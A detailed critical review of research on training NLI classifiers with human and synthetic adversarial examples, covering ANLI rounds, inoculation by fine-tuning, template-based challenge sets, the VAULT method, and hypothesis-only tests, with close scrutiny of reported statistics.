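Whatever the cause, we can't use a model in this state to judge whether similar training data is useful. The result also doesn't show that small edits always harm a model. When Li and colleagues trained BERT on BERT-Attack examples, its accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, too, BERT-Attack examples did less damage than TextFooler examples. The classifier trained on them scored 35.1% on R1 but still fell below chance on R2 and R3, and Sinha and colleagues don't report its results on SNLI or MNLI.

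### Correct labels and attack success

Sinha and colleagues also looked at two other common ways of judging synthetic attacks. They rated 100 examples from each of three methods by hand, then tested the correctly labelled ones on their classifiers.

| Synthetic set | Correct labels | Errors by the base classifier | Errors after training on human R1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 96% | 98% |
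| DI | 39% | 76% | 87% |
| ICE | 78% | 78% | 88% |

They argue that neither label correctness nor attack success rate predicts usefulness, because TextFooler had more correct labels than DI and a higher success rate than both imitation methods, but was the least useful of the three.

The evidence about labels is weak. With 100 examples per method, the 12-point difference between TextFooler and DI is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance. ICE had by far the most correct labels and also the best results on R1 and R2, as we would expect if correct labels matter.

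DI is harder to explain. About a third of its labels would be correct by chance even if the hypotheses had nothing to do with them, and 39% in a sample of 100 isn't clearly different from that. One printed example, supposedly an entailment, is about how proud a band may have been of "our music", which the premise doesn't support. A network can learn from very noisy labels if the errors are spread evenly and there are enough examples, so a slight tendency towards correct labels may have been enough. The extra training may also have helped in a way that doesn't depend on the labels. Training on the same hypotheses with shuffled labels would separate these possibilities, but Sinha and colleagues didn't try this.

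### What the correlations can show

An appendix to the paper gives correlations between each measure of the synthetic data and the resulting accuracy. For MAUVE, the correlations are 0.28 on R1, 0.03 on R2 and −0.18 on R3. None is statistically significant, which Sinha and colleagues take as further evidence that similarity isn't a useful guide.

The paper doesn't say how many datasets went into each correlation, but the p-values reveal it. With $n$ data points and a correlation of $r$, the standard test uses

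$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

The reported correlation for R1, $r = 0.28$ with $p = 0.55$, is consistent with seven data points, the number of synthetic sets in the main results. With seven points, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value is above about 0.75. The 95% confidence interval for the R2 correlation runs from roughly −0.74 to 0.77, so the data are compatible with similarity being very helpful, useless or harmful. The paper correctly reports finding no relationship, but an experiment this small would have missed all but the strongest ones.

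The other rows are based on even less data. The "label noise" values match a recalculation from three methods, TextFooler, DI and ICE. They also use the share of correct labels, not the share of wrong ones. The positive correlations of 0.28, 0.47 and 0.19 therefore mean that cleaner data went with higher accuracy, but with three points a correlation has to exceed 0.99 to be significant.

For attack success, recalculating from four sets (the human R1 data, TextFooler, DI and ICE) reproduces all three printed correlations. The p-value printed for the first, −0.98, is 0.20, which looks like a misprint. With four points, the p-value equals $1 - |r|$, which matches the other two values in the row (0.24 for −0.76 and 0.43 for −0.57) but gives 0.02 for −0.98. The corrected value would be significant at the 5% level, although the paper says that none of the correlations are. This shouldn't change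 anyone's mind, because the correlation weakens to −0.21 without TextFooler and so reflects little more than that one failed training run.

### Training for longer on human data

The DI classifier was trained for more steps than the baseline, which alone might explain its gain. Sinha and colleagues checked this by continuing to train the baseline on the human R1 data and comparing its accuracy on the R1 validation set with the DI classifier's at several points.

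| Accuracy at training step | 6,135 | 12,270 | 18,405 | 24,540 | 30,675 | 36,810 | 42,945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More human R1 data | 40.8% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 38.2% | 38.5% | – |
| DI data | – | 36.4% | 42.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.3% | 41.5% |

They conclude that longer training doesn't produce the same gain. The classifier trained on human data never got back to its first score of 40.8%, while the DI classifier reached 42.2%. But this 1.4-point difference is between the best results of two very unstable runs, and sampling error alone on the validation set is about 1.5 points for each score. The average over the listed steps is 37.6% for the human data and 37.3% for DI. The DI classifier fell to 33.3% twice, which suggests that it was giving the same label to almost every pair.

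The swings also cast doubt on the error margins in the main results. The baseline's standard error on R1 across three runs is 0.03 points, so the runs differed by about one test item out of 1,000. Yet within a single run, accuracy could move by several points between consecutive checkpoints. The three runs probably shared most of their training, in which case the margins leave out much of the variation that a new run would show.

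The control also covers only DI and R1, so it doesn't test whether longer training would have raised accuracy on R2 or R3, and the paper's main claim is about accuracy on those rounds. ICE needs its own control because it used human data differently. The DI classifier trained on R1 first and then on synthetic data, whereas the ICE classifier trained on both together, with the human examples repeated until they made up half of the mix. ICE's gains could come partly from the repetition or the mixing. A fair comparison would mix human R1 data with TextFooler edits in the same proportions.

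### How much synthetic data the gain requires

With only 1,000 synthetic DI hypotheses, R3 accuracy rose from 29.4% to 36.2%, nearly two thirds of the full gain, but R1 accuracy fell from 44.1% to 36.5%, and R2 accuracy was 31.6%. This small amount of noisy data seems to have erased much of what the model had learned from R1 and moved it towards guessing, which improves R3 accuracy because the baseline was below chance.

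More data then helped on every round, up to 850,000 examples. With 1.6 million, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 43.9% on R1 and by less on R2 and R3. The DI result in the main table comes from the size that scored best of the seven on all three test sets, so luck may have raised it somewhat. In the 850,000-example run, the best checkpoint usually came after the model had seen about 30% of the data, or roughly 255,000 examples. A run with 400,000 examples could also have trained on that many, but it scored two to three points lower on every round. Sinha and colleagues call their findings on the amount of data inconclusive, which seems right.

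They also report that about 1,000 human attacks are enough to train a useful generator. With 1,024 R1 examples for the generator and 10,000 synthetic hypotheses, the classifier scored 36.5% on R2 and 36.1% on R3. On R1 it scored 42.7%, still below the baseline. The classifier had already trained on the R1 data in the previous stage, so the whole method used more than 1,000 human examples. The final row of this comparison, in which the generator uses all 16,900 human examples, appears to come from the run with 850,000 synthetic hypotheses, since the scores are the same. With only 10,000 hypotheses from that generator, the classifier scored 32.3% on R2, compared with 36.5% when the generator had learned from 1,024 examples. That makes it doubtful that four-point differences between single runs mean much.

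### The hate-speech comparison

Sinha and colleagues ran a similar experiment on hate speech, using a dataset that people had built in four rounds. In rounds two to four, writers made up posts that fooled the current model, then changed each one slightly to change its correct label. The synthetic attacks came from the second round, and the third and fourth served as future attacks. The scores are AUC values, the probability that the model scores a random hateful post higher for hate than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

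| Training data added | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler edits | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| BERT-Attack edits | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| DI | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ICE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Word substitution gave a gain of 0.02 in the second round of the hate speech dataset, which is less than two standard errors, and no gain in later rounds. Sinha and colleagues point out that half of this dataset was made by small edits, so TextFooler and BERT-Attack examples resemble it more than they resemble ANLI. That is a reasonable explanation for why they helped on hate speech and hurt on ANLI. But the third and fourth rounds contain the same kind of edited pairs, so the format can't explain why only the second round improved. The model probably also learned something particular to the posts in that round, such as their topics or wording.

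On hate speech, DI raised the score by 0.08 in the round it imitated and lowered it by 0.01 in both later rounds, as expected if the gain came entirely from similarity between training and test examples. ICE raised the score by 0.02 in each later round, but these gains are about the size of their standard errors. On ANLI, by contrast, both methods improved accuracy on later rounds. Labelling errors may partly explain the difference. For hate speech, DI learned from pairs of nearly identical posts with opposite labels, and it often wrote a post that fitted the wrong label.

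### The cost on ordinary examples

Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell at each stage. Training on human R1 data lowered MNLI accuracy from 86% to 77%. Adding ICE data raised R2 accuracy by about 11 points but lowered MNLI accuracy by another 11, to 66%. A model that had become better at inference in general should not get worse at easier examples of the same task.

The loss may have more to do with the training procedure than with adversarial data. Nie and colleagues trained BERT-Large on SNLI, MNLI and R1 together and reached the same R1 accuracy, 44.2%, with almost no change on MNLI. Sinha and colleagues trained on the older data first and then on R1 alone, which can easily make a network forget what it learned earlier. Keeping some SNLI and MNLI examples in every stage might have prevented most of the loss, though it could also have changed the gains on R2 and R3.

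### No new attacks on the improved models

R2 and R3 count as future attacks only in a limited sense. People wrote them years earlier to fool RoBERTa models that had never seen DI or ICE data, and Sinha and colleagues collected no new human attacks on the improved classifiers.

The researchers could have run an easier check by making new TextFooler attacks against the DI and ICE classifiers. The paper reports attack success only against the base classifier and two versions trained on human data. It also warns that training on imitated ANLI attacks may make a model less resistant to attacks made by another mechanism, such as TextFooler.

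## Whether gains carry over to attacks made in a different way

Sinha and colleagues found that training on imitations of R1 attacks raised accuracy on R2 and R3, so some robustness seems to carry over from one ANLI round to the next. The original ANLI results can be used to check this with human-written training data, because Nie and colleagues tested every model on all three rounds, including rounds collected after the model's training data. Their results table shows how much each round's attacks help against the others.

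### ANLI's results by round

Each row adds one batch of data to the row above it. "Target" marks a model that the writers in that round tried to fool.

| Training data | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large: SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% (target) | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| + R1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| + R2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| + R3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large: SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
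| + FEVER | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| + R1 | 68.7% | 19.3% (target) | 22.0% |
| + R2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% (target) |
| + R3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Training on the R1 data raised BERT's accuracy by 44 points on R1, 3.7 on R2 and 0.5 on R3. The R1 figure is too high because its baseline is the attacked copy of BERT, which scored zero. Sinha and colleagues' copy scored 21%, and measured from there the gain is closer to 23 points, still about six times the gain on R2.

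BERT does no better than chance on a round it hasn't trained on. Training on R1 brings its accuracy on R2 to 32.6%, and training on R1 and R2 together brings its accuracy on R3 to 33.4%. Adding a round's own examples to the training data raises accuracy on that round by about 13 points, to 45% or 46%. Training on earlier rounds therefore seems to remove some of BERT's systematic errors on later rounds without teaching it to answer correctly.

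Gains do carry over in the other direction, from R2 to R1. Adding the R2 data raised BERT's accuracy on R1 by 13 points, as much as it raised accuracy on R2. BERT was already above chance on R1, so a return to guessing can't explain this. The R2 examples were also written to fool a different model, RoBERTa. But both rounds use Wikipedia passages, and BERT had already trained on R1. The R3 data is more than twice as large as the R2 data, but only a fifth of it comes from Wikipedia, and adding it raised accuracy by 3.8 points on R2 and not at all on R1. This pattern fits the view that gains depend on similar source texts, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that BERT had reached the limit of what it could learn about R1.

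The RoBERTa rows are harder to interpret. Adding R1 data lowered R2 accuracy from 24.2% to 19.3%, but this doesn't show that training on attacks made RoBERTa less robust. R2 consists of examples that fooled a RoBERTa with exactly this training, so that model's score is low by construction. The same applies to the fall from 22.0% to 20.4% on R3 when R2 data was added. The fairest comparison for RoBERTa is the effect of R1 data on R3, because neither of the two models compared was the target of R3. Accuracy went from 22.4% to 22.0%, so training on R1 did not improve accuracy on R3.

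Adding FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia that was not written to fool an NLI model, raised RoBERTa's R1 accuracy by 6.4 points but hardly changed its scores on R2 and R3. Some of the gain on R1 therefore requires only more text of the same kind, not adversarial data.

### Evidence for a broader improvement

Nie and colleagues conclude that "training on more rounds improves robustness" and that more ordinary NLI data would not have the same effect. To support the second claim, they trained RoBERTa on a sample of SNLI and MNLI, then replaced half of the sample with the same amount of ANLI data. Accuracy on the ANLI development sets rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on R1, from 26.1% to 42.9% on R2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% on R3, while SNLI accuracy stayed at about 92%.

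This rules out data quantity alone as the explanation. It doesn't show that the model became robust in general, because all three rounds were in the training data. The claim of robustness is mostly unsupported for rounds that weren't in the training data.

"Adversarial NLI" reports record scores on ordinary NLI for RoBERTa trained with ANLI data, with 92.9% on SNLI and 91.0% on MNLI. RoBERTa already scored 92.6% and 90.8% without that data, so ANLI added at most 0.3 points.

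A RoBERTa model trained only on ANLI provides better evidence of general learning. It scored 86.3% on MNLI, about the same as BERT-Large trained on SNLI and MNLI, which together are almost six times as large as ANLI. A model that had learned only the peculiarities of ANLI could not do this. However, most ANLI training examples are hypotheses that failed to fool the target model. The result therefore shows that ANLI is good NLI training data in general, but it is weaker evidence about the attacks in particular.

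The stress tests, six test sets built automatically in 2018, come closer to testing ANLI-trained models on a different kind of attack. Most were made by altering MNLI examples. Nie and colleagues used them to compare RoBERTa trained with and without ANLI. Where a test set has both matched and mismatched genres, the figures are for the matched genres.

| Stress test | How it works | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
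|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs that require arithmetic or comparing quantities | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonym | A word becomes its opposite, so every label is contradiction | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | 88.0% | 88.4% |
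| Spelling errors | Misspells words | 86.2% | 86.3% |

They say that ANLI seems particularly useful for the first four, but this is true of only two. On the other two, negation and word overlap, RoBERTa scores well above an older model from 2017, and it does equally well without ANLI.

The 18-point gain on numerical reasoning is the most impressive sign of transfer in the paper. It also fits ANLI's content, since many R1 and R2 examples involve numbers. A model that learns about numbers from human attacks and then does better on an automatic test has learned something general, provided the test requires reasoning about numbers, but there is reason to doubt that it does. The antonym gain is also ambiguous, because a model could get it just by predicting contradiction more often.

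### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to find out why a model fails on a challenge set like these. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, train it further on a few examples from the challenge set, and test it on both. They stop this further training when accuracy on the ordinary development set hasn't improved for five passes through the data. They distinguish three outcomes.

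1. Accuracy on the challenge set rises to about the ordinary level, and ordinary accuracy stays high. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind, which the model can learn easily.
2. Neither score changes. The model probably has a weakness that a little more data can't fix.
3. Ordinary accuracy falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two datasets probably conflict in some way, for instance because labels are distributed differently or because one of them contains cues that the other lacks.

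They applied this to five of the stress tests, using ESIM and the decomposable attention model, two pre-BERT NLI systems trained on MNLI.

| Stress test | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap and negation | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for ESIM | 1 |
| Spelling errors and length mismatch | Little improvement, no loss on MNLI | 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | 100 examples closed the gap for ESIM and 750 for the other model, with a large loss on MNLI | 3 |

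ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules get more than 80% of the numerical test right. For instance, the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the examples, and 95% of these are neutral. ESIM could learn such rules quickly, and they would lead to wrong answers on MNLI, where the same phrases appear with the neutral label less often.

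This also weakens the evidence for ANLI. RoBERTa's 80.6% after ANLI training is no higher than three rules can score without any reasoning. RoBERTa didn't train on the stress test itself, so it had less opportunity to learn those rules, and it may well have become better at numbers, but we can't tell from the score alone.

The negation test gives a more direct measure of how much similarity matters. ANLI's 163,000 training examples left RoBERTa at about 62%, while only 100 examples from the test's own generator closed nearly all of the gap for ESIM, a much weaker model. Those 100 examples presumably taught ESIM to ignore "and false is not true", a phrase human attackers would have little reason to write. ESIM's gain alone doesn't show that it understands negation. Liu and colleagues treat a quick recovery as evidence that the test exploited an easily repaired gap in the training data.

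They interpret the second outcome less cautiously, as a fundamental weakness of the model. ESIM's length mismatch gap was only 2.5 points to begin with, so there was little to close. A version of ESIM that also reads individual characters did no better on spelling errors. RoBERTa later scored 86% on the same test without any special training, so the weakness was in that generation of models, not in the task.

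They left out the antonym test because all its examples are contradictions, so a model could master it by always giving that answer. They also tried the method on Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test that adds a distracting sentence to the end of each passage. The BiDAF model closed more than 60% of the gap after 400 examples but lost about 7% on ordinary questions. Earlier work had shown that a model can overcome this attack by ignoring the last sentence, a shortcut an attacker could get around by putting the distracting sentence elsewhere.

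The third outcome also occurs with stronger models. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tried inoculation on RoBERTa-Large, training it on 100, 200 or 300 altered examples of NLI problems in which the premise is a table of facts. Accuracy improved on altered hypotheses whose label had changed, but fell on all three original test sets. The same happened with examples in which the facts in the table had changed. The model's errors seem to have changed from one kind to another. A model that had learned to read the table properly should do well on both the altered and the original examples.

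### Changing the challenge set after training

Inoculation tests a model on examples from the same source as its new training data, so it can't show whether the model has learned something general or only the quirks of one dataset. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by building challenge sets that could be varied in one respect at a time.

They studied two kinds of inference. One is the dative alternation, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", which mean the same thing. The other is comparing quantities. If a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it follows that it lasted more than 2 years, it is false that it lasted less than 5, and it is unclear whether it lasted 8.

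To get many examples with controlled differences, they proceeded as follows.

1. They took suitable sentences from MNLI and replaced at least four parts of each with blanks, keeping the words that mattered for the inference.
2. Crowdworkers filled in each blank separately, and the researchers checked the results.
3. All combinations of the fillings gave hundreds of premises per template.
4. A program produced the hypotheses and their labels by rule.

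The 28 dative templates produced about 91,000 pairs, and the 30 number templates produced about 602,000. The researchers could hold out sentences with more complicated syntax, other verbs or other numbers.

A BERT-base model trained on MNLI did badly on both sets at first. On the dative pairs, it predicted entailment nearly every time, getting 99.9% of the entailments and 2% of the contradictions right. In one contradiction, the premise says that allies promised to lend Italy some of their land, and the hypothesis says that they promised to lend Italy. Almost all the words match, which is probably why the model predicted entailment. On the number pairs, its accuracy was 40%, and it almost never predicted neutral.

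Ordinary inoculation seemed to fix both problems. Training on 4,000 dative examples raised accuracy on the contradictions to 90% and lowered MNLI accuracy by about two points. For the number pairs, the model needed about 10,000 examples to do well and 100,000 to become nearly perfect, and its MNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5 points. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so this was already a stricter test than a random split. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, both results would mostly suggest a gap in MNLI rather than a weakness in the model.

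Rozen and colleagues then trained the model on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges, using the same sentence templates. Accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299 levelled off below 70%, even with 20,000 training examples. Accuracy on numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 was almost the same as on those from 200 to 299. The model did substantially better on new sentences with numbers from the training range.

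A model can get much of the way to an accuracy of just under 70% without comparing any numbers. Suppose the premise is "more than 7" and the hypothesis is "more than" some other number. The label must be entailment if that number is smaller and neutral if it is larger. It can't be contradiction. For every combination of "more than", "less than" and a plain number, at most two of the three labels are possible. A model that reads only these phrases and guesses between the remaining labels gets at least half of the answers right, so any ability to compare unfamiliar numbers accounts for fewer than 20 percentage points of the accuracy.

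Rozen and colleagues suspect that the model memorised pairs of numbers. This is plausible for the narrow range, because the 20 numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs. With three possible phrasings each for the premise and the hypothesis, that makes 3,600 combinations, which 20,000 examples would mostly cover.

However, the model can't have achieved its nearly perfect score on the full range from 2 to 999 by memorising pairs, because that range has almost a million ordered pairs and the model was trained on at most 100,000 examples. It must have learned something about how those numbers are ordered. Perhaps it learned roughly where each number belongs from the comparisons that included it. That would work for new pairs of familiar numbers but not for numbers it had never compared. In that case, the model did generalise, but only within the range its training data covered.

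The results for syntax and verbs were better. A model trained on dative pairs with some verbs did about as well on verbs it hadn't seen. A model trained on simple sentences did worse on complicated ones than a model trained on complicated sentences, but training on complicated sentences caused no problem on simple ones. With numbers, syntax made a difference of at most about three points after 3,000 examples. The same model, trained the same way, could therefore look robust or fragile depending on which feature of the test changed.

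Rozen and colleagues would have found good generalisation if they had varied only the verbs, which is a problem for any claim based on a single held-out set. Overall similarity is also a poor guide to transfer. Replacing 35 with 65 changes a sentence far less than replacing a simple sentence with a long one, yet the model failed when the number changed. These experiments used a small model from 2018 and artificial sentences, so current models may not fail on numbers, but the method would work just as well for testing them.

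### Does human adversarial data help beyond adversarial tests?

Human attacks are more varied than templates, so training on them seems more likely to help in general. Comparing ANLI with MNLI can't show whether it does, because the datasets differ in more than whether annotators were trying to fool a model. ANLI also has longer premises, a different mix of topics, and different annotator pay and label checks. Two studies from 2021 compared adversarial and ordinary data collection more carefully and reached different conclusions.

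Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to two groups. One group wrote questions meant to fool a model that answered them in real time, while the other wrote questions without a model. Because assignment was random, differences between the resulting datasets are unlikely to come from differences between the workers.

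The researchers then trained a variety of question-answering models on each dataset. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but worse on a diverse collection of test sets from other domains. The gain on adversarial datasets from other projects is some evidence of general robustness. But the loss elsewhere suggests that the models adapted to what adversarial questions have in common and became less suited to ordinary ones. A benchmark with only adversarial tests would have shown only the improvement.

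Wallace and colleagues ran their 20 rounds to see what happens when adversarial collection continues for much longer. Writers in a single round tend to exploit the current model's weaknesses, so the data may cover only a narrow range of problems. If the model improves after each round, writers have to find new problems, and over many rounds the data should cover much more of the task. Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages because running such a project at full scale for years would be too expensive.

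Writers produced hypotheses for these passages without a model, with a model that stayed the same throughout, or with a model that was retrained as data came in. By the last round, writers working with the retrained model were producing hypotheses such as "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires counting relatives across a passage. On the test written by NLI researchers, models trained on the adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than models trained on the data collected without a model, for example about 30 errors per 100 items instead of 40.

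This is the best evidence that training on adversarial data can help a model with more than adversarial tests, because nobody wrote the test hypotheses to fool a model.

The test hypotheses were about the same passages as the training hypotheses, though. This doesn't bias the comparison, because all three groups wrote about those passages, but it means Wallace and colleagues only measured whether models could handle new claims about familiar texts. Adversarial data did worse when Kaushik and colleagues tested models on new kinds of text.

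The two findings are therefore compatible. Many rounds on a few passages may cover most of the inferences those passages allow, without helping a model read a different kind of document. Wallace and colleagues expect that collecting data in the same way for many more passages would produce more general robustness. That seems reasonable, but it extrapolates from their experiment. The tasks also differ, and a study of question answering may not predict results in NLI. A randomised NLI study that used many rounds and tested models on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text would help distinguish these explanations.

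### Two recent claims of large gains

Language models can now write hypotheses and check labels, so researchers have begun to automate the whole procedure. In *VAULT*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest improvements on ANLI and MNLI from this approach. They target RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model already trained on SNLI.

1. For each SNLI premise, retrieve SNLI examples with similar premises, equally many for each label.
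2. Show these examples to a large language model, Llama 4 Scout, and ask it to write a hypothesis with a given label.
3. Keep the hypothesis only if the target gets it wrong.
4. Ask three other language models to label it, and keep it only if all three agree with the intended label.
5. Train the target on a mixture of SNLI and the new examples, then repeat.

Roughly 6,000 to 6,600 of about 30,000 candidates remained for each of two retrieval methods. With both methods combined, SNLI accuracy went up by about four points to 92.60%. On ANLI the model started at 75.04% and reached 80.95%. The largest gain was on MNLI, where its accuracy was 54.67% before the retraining and 71.99% after it. The examples were generated from SNLI premises, so ANLI and MNLI should both be held-out tests. If the figures are right, this is substantial transfer from a small amount of synthetic data.

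*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that groups the target's errors into clusters, such as mistakes about negation or numbers, and learns which clusters are worth training on. The system learns this with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses among options based on their features and adjusts its choices according to the reward. The reward is the gain in accuracy on a "robustness validation set", minus penalties for forgetting and for using more data.

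#### Baselines that don't match other results

The starting score of 75% on ANLI is hard to reconcile with anything else known about the benchmark.

| Model | Training data | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, Nie and colleagues | SNLI and MNLI | 31.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large, Nie and colleagues | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 53.7% | 91.0% |
| T5-XXL, listed in the VAULT paper | GNLI | 57.87% | 91.77% |
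| RoBERTa-base, VAULT paper | SNLI | 75.04% | 54.67% |
| RoBERTa-base, VAULT paper | GNLI | 77.07% | 57.61% |
| RoBERTa-base, VAULT paper | SNLI and VAULT examples | 80.95% | 71.99% |

According to these figures, a small model trained only on photo captions scores 44 points higher on ANLI than a larger RoBERTa, and 21 points higher than one trained on ANLI itself. It also scores 20 points higher on ANLI than on MNLI, although ANLI's examples were chosen because they fooled models that did well on MNLI.

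The problem is especially clear for models trained on GNLI, a synthetic dataset of about 685,000 examples. In the same VAULT table, T5-XXL, the largest T5 model, scores 34 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI, while RoBERTa-base scores 19 points higher. Such large gaps in opposite directions are very unlikely if both models were evaluated on the same tests.

The 2026 paper gives starting scores for four more models, all higher on ANLI than on MNLI. RoBERTa-Large scores 75.88% on ANLI, more than twice what Nie and colleagues measured for the same type of model trained on SNLI and MNLI. Since every model shows this pattern, the cause is probably the test data or the scoring rather than one unusual copy of RoBERTa.

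Neither paper breaks its ANLI score down by round, so we can only guess at the cause. The test may have included ANLI training examples. When ANLI was collected, the target models agreed with the writer's label on about 81% of all examples, and most of those examples went into the training set, so such a test would be far easier than the official one. Alternatively, the labels for ANLI and MNLI may have been swapped. That would make ANLI the harder test again, but 54.67% would still be far too high for a model trained on SNLI alone.

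The MNLI baseline of 54.67% is less obviously wrong, because SNLI's captions are very different from MNLI's ten genres. But most of the improvement needed very little of the VAULT method. Training on hypotheses that the language model wrote without retrieved examples, and whose labels nobody checked, already raised accuracy to 67.18%, a gain of 12.5 points out of the total 17.3. Almost any further training might have had a similar effect.

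The 2026 paper describes 40 trials to find the best settings for its own training runs, but its baseline was a model downloaded from a public repository. Some of the gain could come from this difference. A proper control would retrain RoBERTa-base on SNLI alone, with the same search for training settings. The paper's comparison with paraphrased training data doesn't resolve the question, because it gives two different results. After training on paraphrases, RoBERTa-base scores 50.01% on MNLI in one table and 68.42% in another. If the second figure is correct, the adversarial examples would add only 3.6 points over paraphrases.

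#### The same results for two methods

The main results in the 2026 paper match those in the VAULT paper to the second decimal for every combination of retrieval method, filter and data mixture. VAULT had no clusters and no bandit. Two separate sets of training runs would not agree this exactly, so the 2026 paper presumably reports the earlier runs again. In that case, its main table can't show what the bandit adds.

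Its other experiments don't fill the gap. In them, accuracy on ANLI was 80.95% with the full system, 78.20% without clusters and 76.50% with randomly chosen clusters. These results would suggest that the bandit and the clusters help, but VAULT reached the same accuracy as the full system without either.

The headline figure is also in some doubt. Both papers give 80.95% for ANLI with six retrieved examples in one table. In another table, 80.95% is the result with nine examples, and the result with six is 78.95%. The two-point difference is a third of the reported gain.

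#### Why training on failures should help

Kazoom and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect broad improvement. Let $g_s$ measure how strongly an example pushes the model towards relying on a shortcut, such as a word that happens to go with one label. Let $P$ be the ordinary training data and $F$ the selected failures. If a share $\lambda$ of the training data comes from $F$, the average push is

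$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_P[g_s] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_F[g_s].$$

If ordinary examples strengthen the shortcut on average, so that $\mathbb{E}_P[g_s]$ is positive, and failures do not, so that $\mathbb{E}_F[g_s]$ is zero or negative, then mixing in failures weakens the shortcut. The full version of the argument allows for some error in the bandit's selection of failures.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption. That assumption is plausible for the shortcut that caused the failures, since training on examples where a cue gives the wrong answer should make the model rely on that cue less. It may not hold for other shortcuts, including any that the new examples introduce. VAULT's hypotheses average 16 to 17 words, about twice as many as SNLI's, and they often contain "could" and "would". If such words appear with one label more often than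 with the others, the model can replace its old shortcut with a new one. The new shortcut would still help on synthetic test examples from the same generator, but not on attacks that people write.

The similarity scores in the two papers don't help decide between these possibilities. On BERTScore, which compares texts by matching their word embeddings and has a maximum of 1, the combined generated set scores 0.866 against SNLI's training data, 0.855 against MNLI and 0.846 against ANLI. Differences this small can't explain why accuracy rose by 4 points on SNLI and 17 on MNLI. Measuring how much of VAULT's gain on ANLI is real transfer would require testing the models on the official R1, R2 and R3 test sets and comparing them with a RoBERTa-base that received the same retraining without the generated examples.

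## Tests for reliance on surface cues

If adversarial training only replaces one shortcut with another, the model should keep some accuracy without the information needed for the inference. Researchers can test this by hiding the premise, or by deleting words from both sentences, and measuring the accuracy that remains.

### The hypothesis-only test

Two groups introduced the hypothesis-only test for NLI in 2018, one led by Suchin Gururangan and the other by Adam Poliak. They trained classifiers on hypotheses and labels, without premises. Such a classifier should do no better than chance unless the hypotheses contain cues to the labels. Gururangan's group got 67% accuracy on SNLI and 53% on MNLI with a simple text classifier, according to *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026). Negation words were associated with contradiction, and generic nouns such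 as "animal" with entailment.

Later versions use stronger classifiers. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the language model ELECTRA turns the hypothesis into a vector $z$, and the label probabilities are

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Uz + c),$$

where training sets the weights $U$ and $c$. The premise doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation.

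*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) repeated the test with a classifier that uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 54.3% on MNLI and between 42.0% and 43.1% on the three ANLI rounds. ANLI's cues are therefore weaker than MNLI's, but 42% is still far above what guessing could score through sampling error.

Nie and colleagues had already run a stronger version of this test with RoBERTa. They trained models with and without ANLI, so their results also show how much a model can gain from adversarial data without seeing a premise.

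| What RoBERTa sees | Training data | R1 | R2 | R3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| Premise and hypothesis | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Hypothesis only | SNLI, MNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% | 62.0% |
| Hypothesis only | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
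| Hypothesis only | ANLI | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% | 51.9% |

With the extra training data, the hypothesis-only model gained 17 points on both R1 and R2 and 11 on R3, while the full model gained 26, 24 and 22. After this training, the full model leads by 24 points on R1, so it clearly uses the premise. It leads by only 2.6 points on R2 and 1.6 on R3, about the size of the sampling error.

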